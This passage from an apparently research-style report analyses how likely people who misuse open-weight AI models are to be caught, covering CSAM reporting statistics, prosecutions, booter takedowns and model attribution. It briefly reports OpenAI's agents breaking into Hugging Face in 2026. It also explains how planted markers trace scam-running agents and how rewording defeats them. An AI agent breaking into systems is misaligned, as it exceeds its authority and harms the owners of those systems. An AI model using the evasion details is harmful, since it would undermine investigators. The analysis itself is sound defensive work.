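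| A link to AI, but too little information to say what it was | 133,000 |

The rows below Amazon's add up to about 330,000, so rounding or unsorted reports must account for the remaining 70,000 or so.

Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports marked "Generative AI" that NCMEC received in the first half of 2025. Bloomberg later established that Amazon had been scanning its training data for copies of known images of real victims, and that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had also set its scanner to flag doubtful matches, so many of the files may not have been abuse images. *The New York Times* had presented the 485,000 reports as a flood of AI-made abuse images. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, explains the confusion in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*: the CyberTipline's form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked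 for quite different reasons. Amazon told Engadget, in *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have the information needed to make its reports actionable.

In October 2026, after this misreading had been corrected, *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (Tangermann, 2026) still described the 1.5 million reports as instances of AI-generated CSAM.

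The three rows on users who possessed, made or tried to make CSAM add up to 182,000 reports, the total given in NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. This is the closest figure to a count of offences, but it doesn't count offenders, because hundreds of reports may involve the same person, as the Stanford Internet Observatory points out. The total also reflects misuse of hosted tools more than of open-weight models, because no company sees what someone types into a model on a private computer. NCMEC learns of that person only if they send the result, or something else incriminating, through a company's service.

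Even then, the company has to look for the offence. NCMEC received 7 million fewer reports in 2024 than in 2023, after allowing for a change in how companies bundle duplicates. NCMEC's explanation, which Coffren (2025) gave in testimony to the US Senate, was that a few platforms had reported less and several had introduced end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company from reading its users' messages. Reports can therefore fall because companies are detecting fewer offences, even if offenders are committing just as many.

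### How police found the people they caught

The clearest American case involving an open-weight model is that of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man. Prosecutors say he used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, to make thousands of realistic sexual images of young children. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* says that he modified the model. Police found him through his Instagram account rather than through his use of the model. He allegedly told a 15-year-old boy how he made the images and sent him some of them. Instagram reported his account to NCMEC, and that report alerted the police, according to NBC News' *Possession of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery may be protected*.

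A district judge dismissed the charge that Anderegg possessed the images, citing a 1969 Supreme Court decision that people may keep obscene material in their own homes. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026 (*United States v. Anderegg*, Seventh Circuit). Its ruling covers images that show no particular child, and a separate Supreme Court precedent still allows states to punish home possession of images of real children. Anderegg still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor, which the judge refused to dismiss. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (November 2026), the legal scholar Clay Calvert called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

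Unless it does, the ruling limits how likely some offenders are to be punished in the states this court covers. A court there can't convict someone merely for keeping wholly synthetic images at home, even if the police find them. Prosecutors could still charge the person with producing the images, but they would first need a reason to search the house.

In Minnesota, William Haslach took photographs of children at the schools where he worked and used AI to turn them into abuse images. Local police began investigating after a tip about videos that someone had uploaded to a cloud storage service, which could report them, according to Alpha News' *Former school district employee charged with using AI tech*. He later pleaded guilty to attempted production of child pornography and to producing an obscene image of child sexual abuse, the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota announced.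 It isn't clear whether he used an open-weight model.

A jury in Springfield, Missouri, convicted a man named Koppenhaver in June 2026 of receiving child pornography and using AI to make obscene images. Data on his computer showed he had used an image-generating website to depict female celebrities as abused children, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He did not run an open-weight model himself, but the website may have run one on its servers. Investigators also found web searches for child pornography and images he had altered with ordinary photo-editing software, so they had plenty of evidence that didn't depend on AI.

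Most of the suspects in the largest known operation against AI-generated CSAM were customers who bought finished images, so they hadn't misused a model themselves. In November 2024, Danish police arrested a man who ran a website selling abuse images he had made with AI. Customers paid a token sum for a password. Police in other countries then pursued the customers through Operation Cumberland, which Europol coordinated. When Europol announced the operation in February 2025, it had identified 273 suspects, and police had arrested 25. Europol didn't name the model the seller had used.

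One of the four cases involved an open-weight model, Koppenhaver's involved a website, and the other two are unclear. Where the first lead is public, it came from a message, an upload or a sale, and seized devices supplied further evidence. Police found nobody through the model itself, as one would expect with software that runs without contacting anyone. The cases can't show how common sharing is among offenders, because if police find only people who share, every prosecution will involve sharing even if most offenders never share anything.

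Police may also be able to find offenders through their victims. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM from 2024 and 2025, and in many of those cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. When an image shows a recognisable child, police can start with the adults who had photographs of that child, but they can't do this when the child doesn't exist.

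It is even harder to assess how often people who make sexual images of adults are caught, because neither the IWF nor NCMEC counts these images. A woman who discovers a fake nude of herself may have a good idea who made it without any forensic work, particularly if it is circulating at her school or workplace. Even then, the police may not act, given how many cyber-enabled cases they drop in Britain.

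### Offenders who stay offline

Offenders know that using an online service exposes them. Europol (2026) describes a dark-web forum solely for making and distributing AI-generated CSAM, with more than 165,000 registered accounts in March 2026. Some people may have several accounts, and many may only look at what others post. Members mostly advise one another to run models only on their own machines, and the forum bans requests for online image generators.

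That rule is indirect evidence that these offenders care about how likely they are to be caught. They avoid hosted tools because a provider might report them, but apparently they haven't stopped offending, and open-weight models let them continue without that risk.

Rebecca Portnoff, an expert on AI and child safety, told Bloomberg for an October 2026 investigation that offenders were using more than 500 open models to make child sexual abuse material, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier. In the interview, which Tangermann quotes, she said that the lack of oversight on a private system gives offenders "a perceived sense of safety". The evidence suggests that this perception is mostly accurate.

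Police also struggle to follow up the leads they do get. North Dakota's investigators received about 2,700 online tips about CSAM in 2025, a record for the state. Cassidy Halseth, who commands the state's task force on internet crimes against children, said in Route Fifty's *AI driving rise in child sexual abuse material cases* (2026) that AI had made these crimes harder to detect and investigate. Drew Evans, the head of Minnesota's state investigation bureau, said in the Star Tribune's *AI-generated images depicting child sexual abuse turning up* that all such cases deserve attention "but you have to triage". Police will probably have to put a tip about a child in immediate danger ahead of one about a picture of a child who doesn't exist.

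### Plausible ranges for certainty

The ranges below are inferences from this evidence, not measurements. Each is a rough estimate of the chance that someone who offends for a year is eventually caught and punished for that year's offenses.

| Misuse | Offender's situation | Plausible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | Makes images at home and shares nothing | Below 0.5% |
| Sexual images | Shares them through services that look for abuse | 1% to 15% |
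| Cybercrime and fraud | Lives where police cooperate with the victim's country | 0.3% to 5% |
| Cybercrime and fraud | Lives where they do not | Close to zero |
| Mass-casualty weapons | Only asks a local model questions | Below 1% |
| Mass-casualty weapons | Buys materials or recruits helpers | Perhaps 5% to 70% |

The range for people who share sexual images comes from multiplying three chances. If a service detects half of these people in a year, half of its reports contain enough information to act on, and one actionable report in five ends in punishment, the chance of punishment is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5%. Only the second figure is based on data, since NCMEC classed 49% of all its reports in 2022 as actionable. The other two are guesses, and lower or higher guesses give roughly 1% and 15%. The range applies to CSAM and is probably too high for sexual images of adults, because companies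 have no comparable reporting system for them and some places have no law against making them.

The lower end of the range for cybercrime is the earlier estimate, which assumes 10 complaints per offender. The upper end assumes 100 complaints per offender and allows for some convictions that the federal count misses. Using an open-weight model probably changes these odds only a little, because a fraudster still has to contact victims and collect their money, and both can leave a trail.

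Every range except the one in the last row is well below roughly 30%, the level at which Loughran and colleagues found that perceived risk began to deter young offenders. If the true figures were twice as high, only the highest estimate for people who share sexual images would reach that level.

The figures for weapons are the least reliable. There seems to be no well-documented prosecution of anyone who used an open-weight model to prepare a mass-casualty attack, and no count of people who have tried. The police have no way to notice someone who only asks questions on a private machine. The chance of being caught rises when that person orders materials, rents a laboratory or confides in a friend. The range is wide because the size of the increase depends on whether the supplier or friend reports them.

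After an attack, a government would put far more effort into finding the person responsible than it puts into investigating a fraud. The attacker would probably be caught, though it could take years. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax to US newsrooms and senators, killing five people. The FBI took nearly seven years to settle on a suspect, who died before prosecutors could charge him.

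## What has reduced other online offences whose perpetrators are hard to identify?

Police could seldom trace some online offences to a person long before AI models could be downloaded. Governments, companies and charities responded by suing or arresting a few offenders, closing websites, showing warnings and cutting off payments. Studies of several of these efforts are the best available evidence on what deters offenders who are rarely caught. In these studies, offending often fell, but usually only for weeks or months.

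### A treaty against denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. In one common method, the attacker sends small requests to badly configured servers and gives the victim's address as the sender's. The servers send much larger replies to the victim, who sees the servers' addresses but not the attacker's. Researchers can still count these attacks by running decoy servers, called honeypots, that attackers mistake for usable ones, so they can tell whether the crime is rising or falling without knowing who commits it.

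Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, studied how attacks on countries changed when they began to enforce the Convention on Cybercrime. Members of this 2001 treaty agree to outlaw computer crimes and help one another investigate them. The study covered attacks on 106 countries, recorded on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Attacks on enforcing countries fell by 11.8% on average. HKUST (2017), the Hong Kong university where Hui works, reports a fall of up to 68.7% for countries that enforced the whole treaty.

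Of the 23 treaty members in the sample, 12 had opted out of some provisions, and attacks on them did not decline. Refusing to preserve stored computer data for foreign police mattered in particular, because connection logs may be the only way to trace an attack to a person, and internet providers delete them after a while. The countries that opted out had also joined the treaty, so the prospect of police cooperating across borders seems to have deterred attackers more than the existence of a law.

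This effect did not fade. The gap between enforcing and non-enforcing countries widened over time, but partly because attacks on the non-enforcing ones increased. Attackers can easily choose victims in another country, so some of the apparent reduction was displacement. Governments also choose when to join a treaty, and one that takes cybercrime seriously enough to join may be improving its defences at the same time, which could also reduce attacks.

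Hui and colleagues also collected posts from hacker forums, in which users advised one another to route attacks through countries whose police would not cooperate. Users disagreed widely about the risk of being caught. One put the chance of a police visit at 10% to 20% in the United States and 40% to 50% in Europe, while another wrote that nobody ever gets caught. Because the posts are a selection, we can't tell from them which view was more common.

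### Seizing the sites that sell attacks

Launching a denial-of-service attack no longer takes any skill, because websites known as booters will attack any address a customer enters for $10 to $20 a month. Police believe most customers are minors. Many want to knock an opponent out of an online game, and many wrongly think this is legal.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) fitted a statistical model to weekly attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and for school holidays, when attacks rise. It then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions and matched these to police actions and other events. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar model to four sets of attack records to study the operation against booters that began in December 2022, the largest up to then. The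 last two rows of the table come from this second study.

| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A UK court sentences a man over the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentences an author of the attack software Mirai, amid other police actions (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
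| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 49 web addresses (December 2022) | 20% to 40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| US authorities seize 13 more (May 2023) | No clear effect | None |

Two of the court cases coincided with drops, but others did not. In April 2017 a British court sentenced a 19-year-old to 24 months for running Titaniumstresser, a booter that had reportedly carried out 1.7 million attacks, and no significant drop followed. Collier and colleagues conclude that publicity about sentences has no consistent effect. They cite Ladegaard's research on online drug markets, where sellers' revenue appeared to rise after a high-profile sentence. Because Collier and colleagues found the drops first and looked for explanations afterwards, they may have attributed some drops to events that did not cause them.

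The longest fall in attacks followed the action that took the least effort. HackForums did not sell attacks, but customers used one section of it to find and compare booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. Its owner closed that section after a phone call from an FBI agent, and attacks on British targets fell by 48% for 15 weeks. Police in more than a dozen countries also arrested 34 people in December 2016, mostly over buying attacks, so the closure may not explain the whole fall.

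Seizures did displace customers to other booters. The December 2018 operation closed two of the three largest, and the survivor ended up with about 60% of a recovering market. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the same operation with traffic data from two internet providers and a major exchange point, where networks connect to one another. They also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter was soon running again at a new address. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the seizure.

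By the time of the 2022 operation, some operators kept spare web addresses ready. In the first wave, the FBI took down 48 booters, about half of those then working, and 25 came back, typically within a day. The new sites drew 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones, but the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that customers had found new booters or other ways to attack. In the second wave, all 11 booters that lost their addresses returned, half of them within 42 hours, presumably because the less committed operators had left after the first wave. The first wave's effect may be overstated, because attacks often dip around Christmas anyway.

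A 32% fall for ten weeks prevents about as many attacks as stopping all of them for three weeks. That is worthwhile for one operation, but keeping attacks down all year would take about five such operations. The second wave suggests that later ones achieve less.

### Telling would-be buyers that it is a crime

Between December 2017 and June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for booters, which carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee, that these attacks were illegal. Attacks on British and American targets had both been rising in 2017. During the campaign, attacks levelled off in Britain but rose faster in the United States. Attacks on British targets began to grow again a few months after the campaign ended. It cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues.

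Collier and colleagues think the advertisements worked by correcting newcomers' belief that booters were harmless and more or less legal. They doubt that the effect came from making buyers more afraid of getting caught. Existing customers may have ignored the advertisements.

Later campaigns did not clearly repeat the success. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, comparing each country with similar ones that had no campaign. Five made no significant difference. Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal but rose by 30% in the Netherlands during its second campaign. Attack counts vary so much from week to week that two significant results in opposite directions could easily be due to chance, and a modest effect could go unnoticed.

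British police also visited suspected booter users at home during the NCA's campaign, and those visits may explain some of its apparent success. Moneva and Leukfeldt add that the British finding may not have been robust. Advertisements are cheap enough to keep trying on people who don't know the law, but the evidence that they work is weak. Of the eight campaigns, only the British and Portuguese ones coincided with a clear improvement, and one coincided with a rise.

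The NCA also set up fake booters, where visitors could register before learning that the police ran the site. These attracted about 7,000 visits in two months, nearly all within a short period around the first wave of seizures. The NCA hoped to make customers distrust every booter, and afterwards some forum users warned others about police traps. Vu and colleagues found more talk of arrest on HackForums than five years earlier, when users had mostly dismissed the British police as incapable. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the fake sites.

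### Warnings to people searching for abuse images

Since February 2021, Pornhub has shown a warning to people in the UK whose searches include terms linked to CSAM. In March 2022 it added reThink, a chatbot that directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service for people worried about their sexual interest in children. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) found that searches triggering the warning fell from 101 per 100,000 in July 2021 to 80 in July 2022. In July 2023, when the chatbot was off for a few weeks, the rate was 88. This suggests that the chatbot added to the warning's effect, although the warning's wording had also changed twice that spring and summer.

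The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times but led to only 1,656 requests for information and at least 68 calls or chats with the helpline. Some callers were terrified that they were on a watch list or would go to jail, so for them, at least, the on-screen message had raised the perceived risk without any police work.

In about 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning, the user never triggered another. Scanlan and colleagues suggest that these users desisted, but there are other explanations. A session is the history stored by one browser, so a person who opens a private window or switches to another device starts a new session. The data begin after the warning was introduced, so nobody knows how many people would have made only one such search anyway. Some search terms, such as "young teen", are ambiguous. Users may also have concluded that Pornhub didn't have what they wanted and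 looked elsewhere.

The evaluation provides the least evidence about determined offenders. Of the roughly 2.2 million sessions that triggered a warning, there were 5,637 in which users kept searching through repeated warnings. Among sessions with eight or more warnings, the share of searches that triggered one was not significantly lower at the end than at the beginning. Even these users were searching a mainstream site that says it checks every video before publication. Members of the dark-web forum that Europol described, who trade advice on running models offline, would probably never see such a warning.

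The evidence that warnings can change casual behaviour is somewhat better. Moneva and Leukfeldt describe an experiment in which some warning banners halved visits to a site advertising "barely legal" pornography. That material is legal, so the people who turned back may have had little reason to persist.

### Suing a few file sharers for a lot of money

The American music industry tried severe penalties. Between 2003 and 2008, the Recording Industry Association of America sued or threatened to sue about 35,000 people for sharing songs online. Most of those who settled paid a few thousand dollars. Anyone who went to trial risked damages of up to $150,000 per song, and in 2009 a jury ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman, to pay $1.92 million for sharing 24 songs. The courts later reduced this to $222,000.

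About 20 million Americans were sharing files, so the risk of becoming one of the 35,000 people sued was about one in 3,000 a year. The first lawsuits still seemed to frighten people. In surveys by the Pew Internet Project, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, then rose to 18% by February 2004. Some of the fall may have come from people who kept downloading but stopped admitting it.

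In *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (2006), Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues tracked how many files more than 2,000 people shared. People who shared many files, whom the music industry had threatened with legal action first, cut back more than those who shared few. But plenty of music remained available, because music stays on a network as long as some members keep sharing it.

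Such a threat can wear off quickly, as it did in Sweden. From April 2009, a new law let copyright holders ask a court to make internet providers identify file sharers. Adermon and Liang (2014) estimate in *Piracy and Music Sales* that internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% in the first six months. The effects then almost disappeared, probably because copyright holders brought hardly any cases. File sharers had apparently overestimated the risk at first and then learned from experience, much as the young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix did.

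### Finding the banks behind spam

Spam sellers could replace most of what they used within hours, but the bank accounts that took their card payments were harder to replace. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko et al., 2011) followed three months of spam to the websites it advertised, recorded who supplied the web addresses and servers, and used more than 100 purchases to identify the banks that took the money. Three banks handled the card payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, software and fake luxury goods in the study. A new web address costs a few dollars, but opening an account to accept cards takes paperwork and a bank willing to deal with the seller.

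This study mapped the trade but didn't test a way to stop it, so it can't show how large an effect would be or how long it would last. *Priceless* (McCoy et al., 2012) examined that question and found that banks closed sellers' accounts when owners of the counterfeited brands made test purchases and complained to the card networks. Some sellers gave up when the complaints continued. Nobody had to identify the spammers, because losing the account made the business less profitable regardless of who ran it.

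Booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, also lost customers when PayPal closed their accounts. Collier and colleagues cite a study of one booter, vDOS, in which only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. The site probably remained profitable until police arrested its alleged operators. Cryptocurrency has become easier to use since then, so a seller today might keep more customers.

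### Ten investigators and 1,000 offenders

Police with few investigators can make consequences more certain for some offenders by concentrating on them. In focused deterrence, police choose a small number of people, warn them directly that any further offence will bring a response, offer help to those who want to stop, and carry out the threat if they reoffend. The best-known example is Operation Ceasefire in Boston, which warned street gangs in 1996 that a killing by one member would bring police attention to the whole gang. Killings of young people then fell by 63%. Braga, Weisburd and Turchan (2018) reviewed 24 evaluations of such programmes and found a moderate reduction in crime on average. None of the evaluations was a randomised trial, and the better-designed ones found smaller effects.

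Suppose 10 investigators can each complete one case a year, and 1,000 offenders are active. If the investigators choose cases at random, each offender has a 1% chance of being caught each year. If offenders ignore any risk below about 30%, as the threshold found by Loughran and colleagues implies, a 1% chance will not deter them.

Now suppose the police warn 20 of the offenders that anyone on the list who offends again will be investigated first. Even if all 20 ignore the warning, each faces a 50% risk of being caught. If 15 believe it and stop, five investigators can catch the five who continue. The remaining five investigators can then back the same threat against another 10 people. If one person in four always persists, the list can grow to 40 people, of whom 10 persist and occupy the whole team. The team still catches 10 people a year, but the other 30 have stopped offending.

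The order matters because if the police had warned all 40 at once, each would have faced a risk of only 25%, which might be too low to stop anyone. The example also assumes that every investigation succeeds. If only half do, the first list must shrink to 10 names to keep the risk at 50%. The 960 people not on the list now face no risk at all, which does little harm if a 1% risk wasn't deterring them. It does more harm if the list is public, because everyone else then knows they are safe.

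Police need names to make such a list. For booters, they could get names from customer databases. After the records of a booter called LizardStresser leaked, British police visited about 50 people who had registered with it. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home hasn't registered anywhere. Police could still focus on the most active sellers of abusive images or the publishers of uncensored variants, but they would often have only a pseudonym. The person using it has little reason to believe a threat unless the police can show that they know who he is.

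### What an offender with a downloaded model can do without

Someone who buys a denial-of-service attack has to go back to a booter, a site that sells them, for the next one. When the FBI seized a booter, its customers lost access that day and had to look for a replacement. File sharers had to connect to a network that showed their internet address to strangers, and spam sellers needed a bank. Running a downloaded model requires no continuing service, seller or connection, so if a government closed a site that distributes models, people who already had the files could keep using them.

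Fraudsters still have to collect their victims' money, so the study of spam payments is still relevant to fraud. Anyone building a mass-casualty weapon still has to obtain materials. For a person who makes sexual images on a laptop and shows them to nobody, the closest parallel is the people who kept searching Pornhub despite the warnings, although Pornhub had access to what those people typed.

Booter customers were also unusually easy to discourage. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through known proxies, which hide a visitor's IP address, and none came through Tor, an anonymity network. Offenders who know to run a model offline have thought harder about avoiding the police, and a notice that their conduct is illegal is unlikely to surprise them.

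The effects would also be much harder to measure. Researchers used honeypots to count attacks every week, so they could see the effect of each seizure fade. No such count exists for images made on private machines, so a government that tried to reduce them might never learn whether it had succeeded.

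## Can harmful output be traced to a model and then to a person?

Someone who runs a model at home leaves no account or log with its developer, but police can still examine whatever that person sends out. An image or a scam message may carry traces of the model that made it. Model attribution means identifying which model produced an output, and offender attribution means identifying who was responsible for an act.

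When harmful output is traced to a hosted model, the provider's logs can lead to the person who generated it. No provider keeps such logs for a downloaded model, so if 5,000 people have the same file, proving that the file produced an image doesn't show which of them generated it.

Identifying the model that produced an output has uses besides tracing the offender. A developer can learn that offenders have adopted its model, and a model host can learn which altered copy to remove. After police seize a computer, identifying the model can help them match an image to the files on the disk. In cases involving mass-casualty weapons, there is often no output to examine, because someone who asks a private copy of a model for help has no reason to publish the answers.

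### When output identifies a model

In *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (2024), Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle asked whether an investigator with unlimited output from a model could always identify that model. They treat each model as a formal language, meaning the set of all texts it can produce. The investigator reads an endless stream in which each of those texts eventually appears, and guesses a model after each one. The investigator succeeds by eventually settling on the right model and never switching again. This test, called identification in the limit, comes from a 1967 paper by E. Mark Gold. Whether the investigator can always succeed depends on how many candidate models there are and on whether they differ in which texts they can produce or only in how often they produce them.

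| Candidate models | How the models are described | Can the investigator always succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many | By which texts they can produce | No |
| Infinitely many | By the probability of each text | No |
| A finite list | By which texts they can produce | Yes |
| A finite list | By the probability of each text | No |

An infinite list of possible models causes trouble even in a language with a single letter, x. Suppose one model can write only x, another x and xx, another up to xxx, and so on without end, while one further model can write any number of x's. An investigator who has seen nothing longer than xxxxx can't tell whether the source stops at five or never stops. If he always names the most limited model that fits, he will never stop changing his answer when the source is the unlimited model. If he ever settles on the unlimited model, he will be wrong whenever the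 longest string he has seen is the source's limit. With a finite list, the output eventually exceeds every limit lower than the source's own, so he can settle on the most limited model that fits.

Real language models assign some probability to almost every possible next word, so nearly all of them could in principle produce the same texts. Cebrian and colleagues argue that fine-tuning creates an endless ladder of this kind, since anyone could train a model to produce only a chosen set of texts, but this describes real models poorly. Real models differ in how likely they are to produce each text, so the last row of the table is the relevant one.

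That row is also the paper's new result, and its proof again uses only the letter x. Two models can both write any number of x's, but the first writes an even number half the time and the second only one time in six. Gold's rules let an adversary arrange the stream, as long as every text appears at least once. The adversary can therefore show x, xx, xxx and so on in order for either model, and because the two streams are identical, no investigator can tell which model is the source.

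If the texts instead arrive as the model generates them, the investigator can tell the two models apart by counting. Among 100 texts, about 50 would be expected to have even length if they came from the first model, and about 17 if they came from the second. A single text also helps a little, because the first model is three times as likely to produce one of even length. Cebrian and colleagues concede that random samples would reveal the difference. They nevertheless call their setting the most favourable one for defenders because the data never run out, although it gives the investigator none of the frequency information that statistical methods rely on.

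Real cases fall in between. A man who generates 100 images and posts one chooses which image investigators see. But he can only choose based on what he notices, and people can't see most of the traces that identify a model.

Statistical methods also choose from a short list of candidate models. *kNNProxy* (2026) describes one that estimates how probable a text would be under each candidate and picks the model with the highest probability. It was right 84% of the time overall across four older models, and 94% of the time for Llama 2, the only one with open weights.

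The list of suspects may not stay short. Cebrian and colleagues took 359 known language models and 112 datasets, as of January 2025, and counted how many variants people could make by fine-tuning. With C closed models, O open ones and D datasets, and at most one dataset per variant, the number of candidates is

N = C + O × (1 + D)

The number of possible variants came to more than 30,000 by 2025 and had been doubling every 0.50 years. Allowing two datasets per variant raises the number to about a million and shortens the doubling time to 0.36 years. Allowing three gives nearly ten million, doubling every 0.28 years. Most of these variants probably don't exist. The formula also treats them all as equally worth checking, although offenders tend to share a few favourites.

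Computing power is less of an obstacle than Cebrian and colleagues suggest. They calculate that a leading supercomputer would need 200 years to compare a year of AI-generated text from the whole United States with every known model. But a fraud investigation needs to compare only one long document, which would take the same supercomputer 1.3 seconds under the same optimistic assumptions. Investigators can't compare the document with a model variant that its maker never published.

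### How accurate model attribution is now

For text, asking a strong model to identify the developer gives the best results. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 developers for *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight developers, accuracy was at most 35%. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. One possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's output and so copies that model's style.

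Text attribution is therefore weakest for open-weight models, which leave no log to use instead. Scam messages may also be harder to attribute than stories, because they are much shorter and the sender might edit them.

Image attribution is more accurate. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) trained a small neural network to predict which generator made each 64-by-64-pixel square of an image, then combined the predictions for the whole image. The network detects faint regularities that a generator leaves in the pixels, much as a camera sensor leaves its own pattern of noise. It identified the right generator for 98.9% of images in a test with 25 candidates, and 95.0% in another with 27 candidates and images collected online. A version trained to handle damaged images remained fairly accurate after compression, resizing and cropping, but less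 so after heavy blur.

Livne and colleagues then removed ten of the 27 generators from training to test how the network handled images from unfamiliar generators. Its confidence on these images was often low enough to flag them as unknown. It did worst on images from fine-tuned variants of a generator in its training set, which it attributed with high confidence to a related generator. Offenders who make abusive images mostly use such variants, and websites already host hundreds of thousands of distinct model files. The network would probably lead police to the wrong file within the right family of models.

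### Planting markers for an agent to read

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or an email account, so that it can carry out a task by itself. Someone attacked by an agent sees its messages but can't see which account is running it. The model's provider can see that account but doesn't see the attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the two companies investigated separately, and Hugging Face learned who was responsible only after the companies connected their investigations.

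Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to trace an agent's messages to a session with its model provider. If an agent is running a scam by text message, an investigator takes over the victim's side of the conversation and mentions a made-up reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19. The agent has to pass the message to its model before it can reply, so the code enters the provider's log. The investigator then gives the provider the code and the time, and the provider searches for the code in the sessions active at that moment.

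A careful scammer can defeat this with a program that rewords every message before the model reads it. Chocron and colleagues also tested markers meant to survive rewording, such as a mood, a topic or a habit of speech. The investigator secretly picks five markers from a list of 30 and works them into the conversation. The provider then looks for sessions that show at least three of the five. This method found 96.4% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. General rewording cut the success rate to 83.1%. When the scammer knew the whole list and rewrote every marker on it, the rate fell to 19.2%.

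A false match rate of 1.5% is high for a busy provider. If 10,000 conversations were active at the time, about 150 innocent ones would match. A stricter rule, requiring six of nine markers, wrongly matched 0.20%, or 20 in 10,000, but found only 79.0% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues intend the matches as a shortlist for people to review.

This method depends on a provider that keeps logs, so it covers open-weight models only when a company such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI runs them for customers. Chocron and colleagues place people who run models on their own machines outside their scope. They argue that even malicious operators prefer hosted models because those are the most capable and the easiest to use, and they cite a suspected Chinese state group that used Claude Code to spy on about 30 targets. That argument has weakened now that open-weight models are only months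 behind the leading ones. Offenders who hear that police plant markers also have another reason to download a model and run it themselves.

### A different copy for each recipient

Developers could mark the weights themselves. Fernandez (2025) explains in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* that film studios already do something similar with DVDs, hiding a different mark in each copy so they can tell whose copy was leaked. Fernandez also develops ways to mark the weights of large language models without further training.

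These marks work because many arrangements of a model's weights compute exactly the same thing. Swapping two units inside a network, along with all their connections, doesn't change the output. Even ten units have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and a large model has thousands of units in each layer, so a developer can give every recipient a different arrangement.

Because all the copies behave identically, nothing in an image or a text shows which copy produced it. The developer can read the mark only after someone finds the files, for example on a seized computer or a file-sharing site. The developer then learns who first received that copy. If that person uploaded it and 10,000 strangers downloaded it, all 10,000 downloads have the same mark. A recipient who knows about the scheme can also erase the mark by shuffling the units again before passing the files on.

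Marked copies could still deter leaks when a developer gives weights to a few dozen named partners, each of whom has a contract and a reputation to lose. They do little once the model is on a public website. A developer could mark each download separately, but the mark would lead only to the name the downloader gave, which may be false.

### Multiplying the chances

Investigators must complete four steps in order to trace a harmful output to a model and then to a person. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

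| Step | Chance of success | Overall chance if only this step became certain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone detects the harm | 0.5 | 1.8% |
| Investigators identify the model | 0.6 | 1.5% |
| They find the account that downloaded it | 0.1 | 9% |
| They connect the account to a person | 0.3 | 3% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.009, or about one case in 110. Finding the download account is the weakest step. A perfect method of identifying models would raise the overall chance only from 0.9% to 1.5%, while a reliable way to find the account would raise it tenfold. If the account step stays at 0.1, the overall chance can't exceed 10% even if the other three steps always succeed, well below Loughran and colleagues' threshold of about 30%.

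A chance of 0.1 may be too high. Investigators can identify the offender only if the model host requires an account and keeps download records, and the offender downloaded the file there rather than getting it from a friend or another site. They must then pick one account out of thousands. The chance of prosecution and conviction would be lower still.

The police who caught the offenders described earlier did not trace output to a model, because a message, an upload or a sale led them directly to the person. An offender's own writing may become another direct lead. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 single Reddit comments, with no web access and no list of candidates. It named the right username for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. Someone who publishes uncensored model variants under one pseudonym and chats about them under another might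 be identifiable this way.

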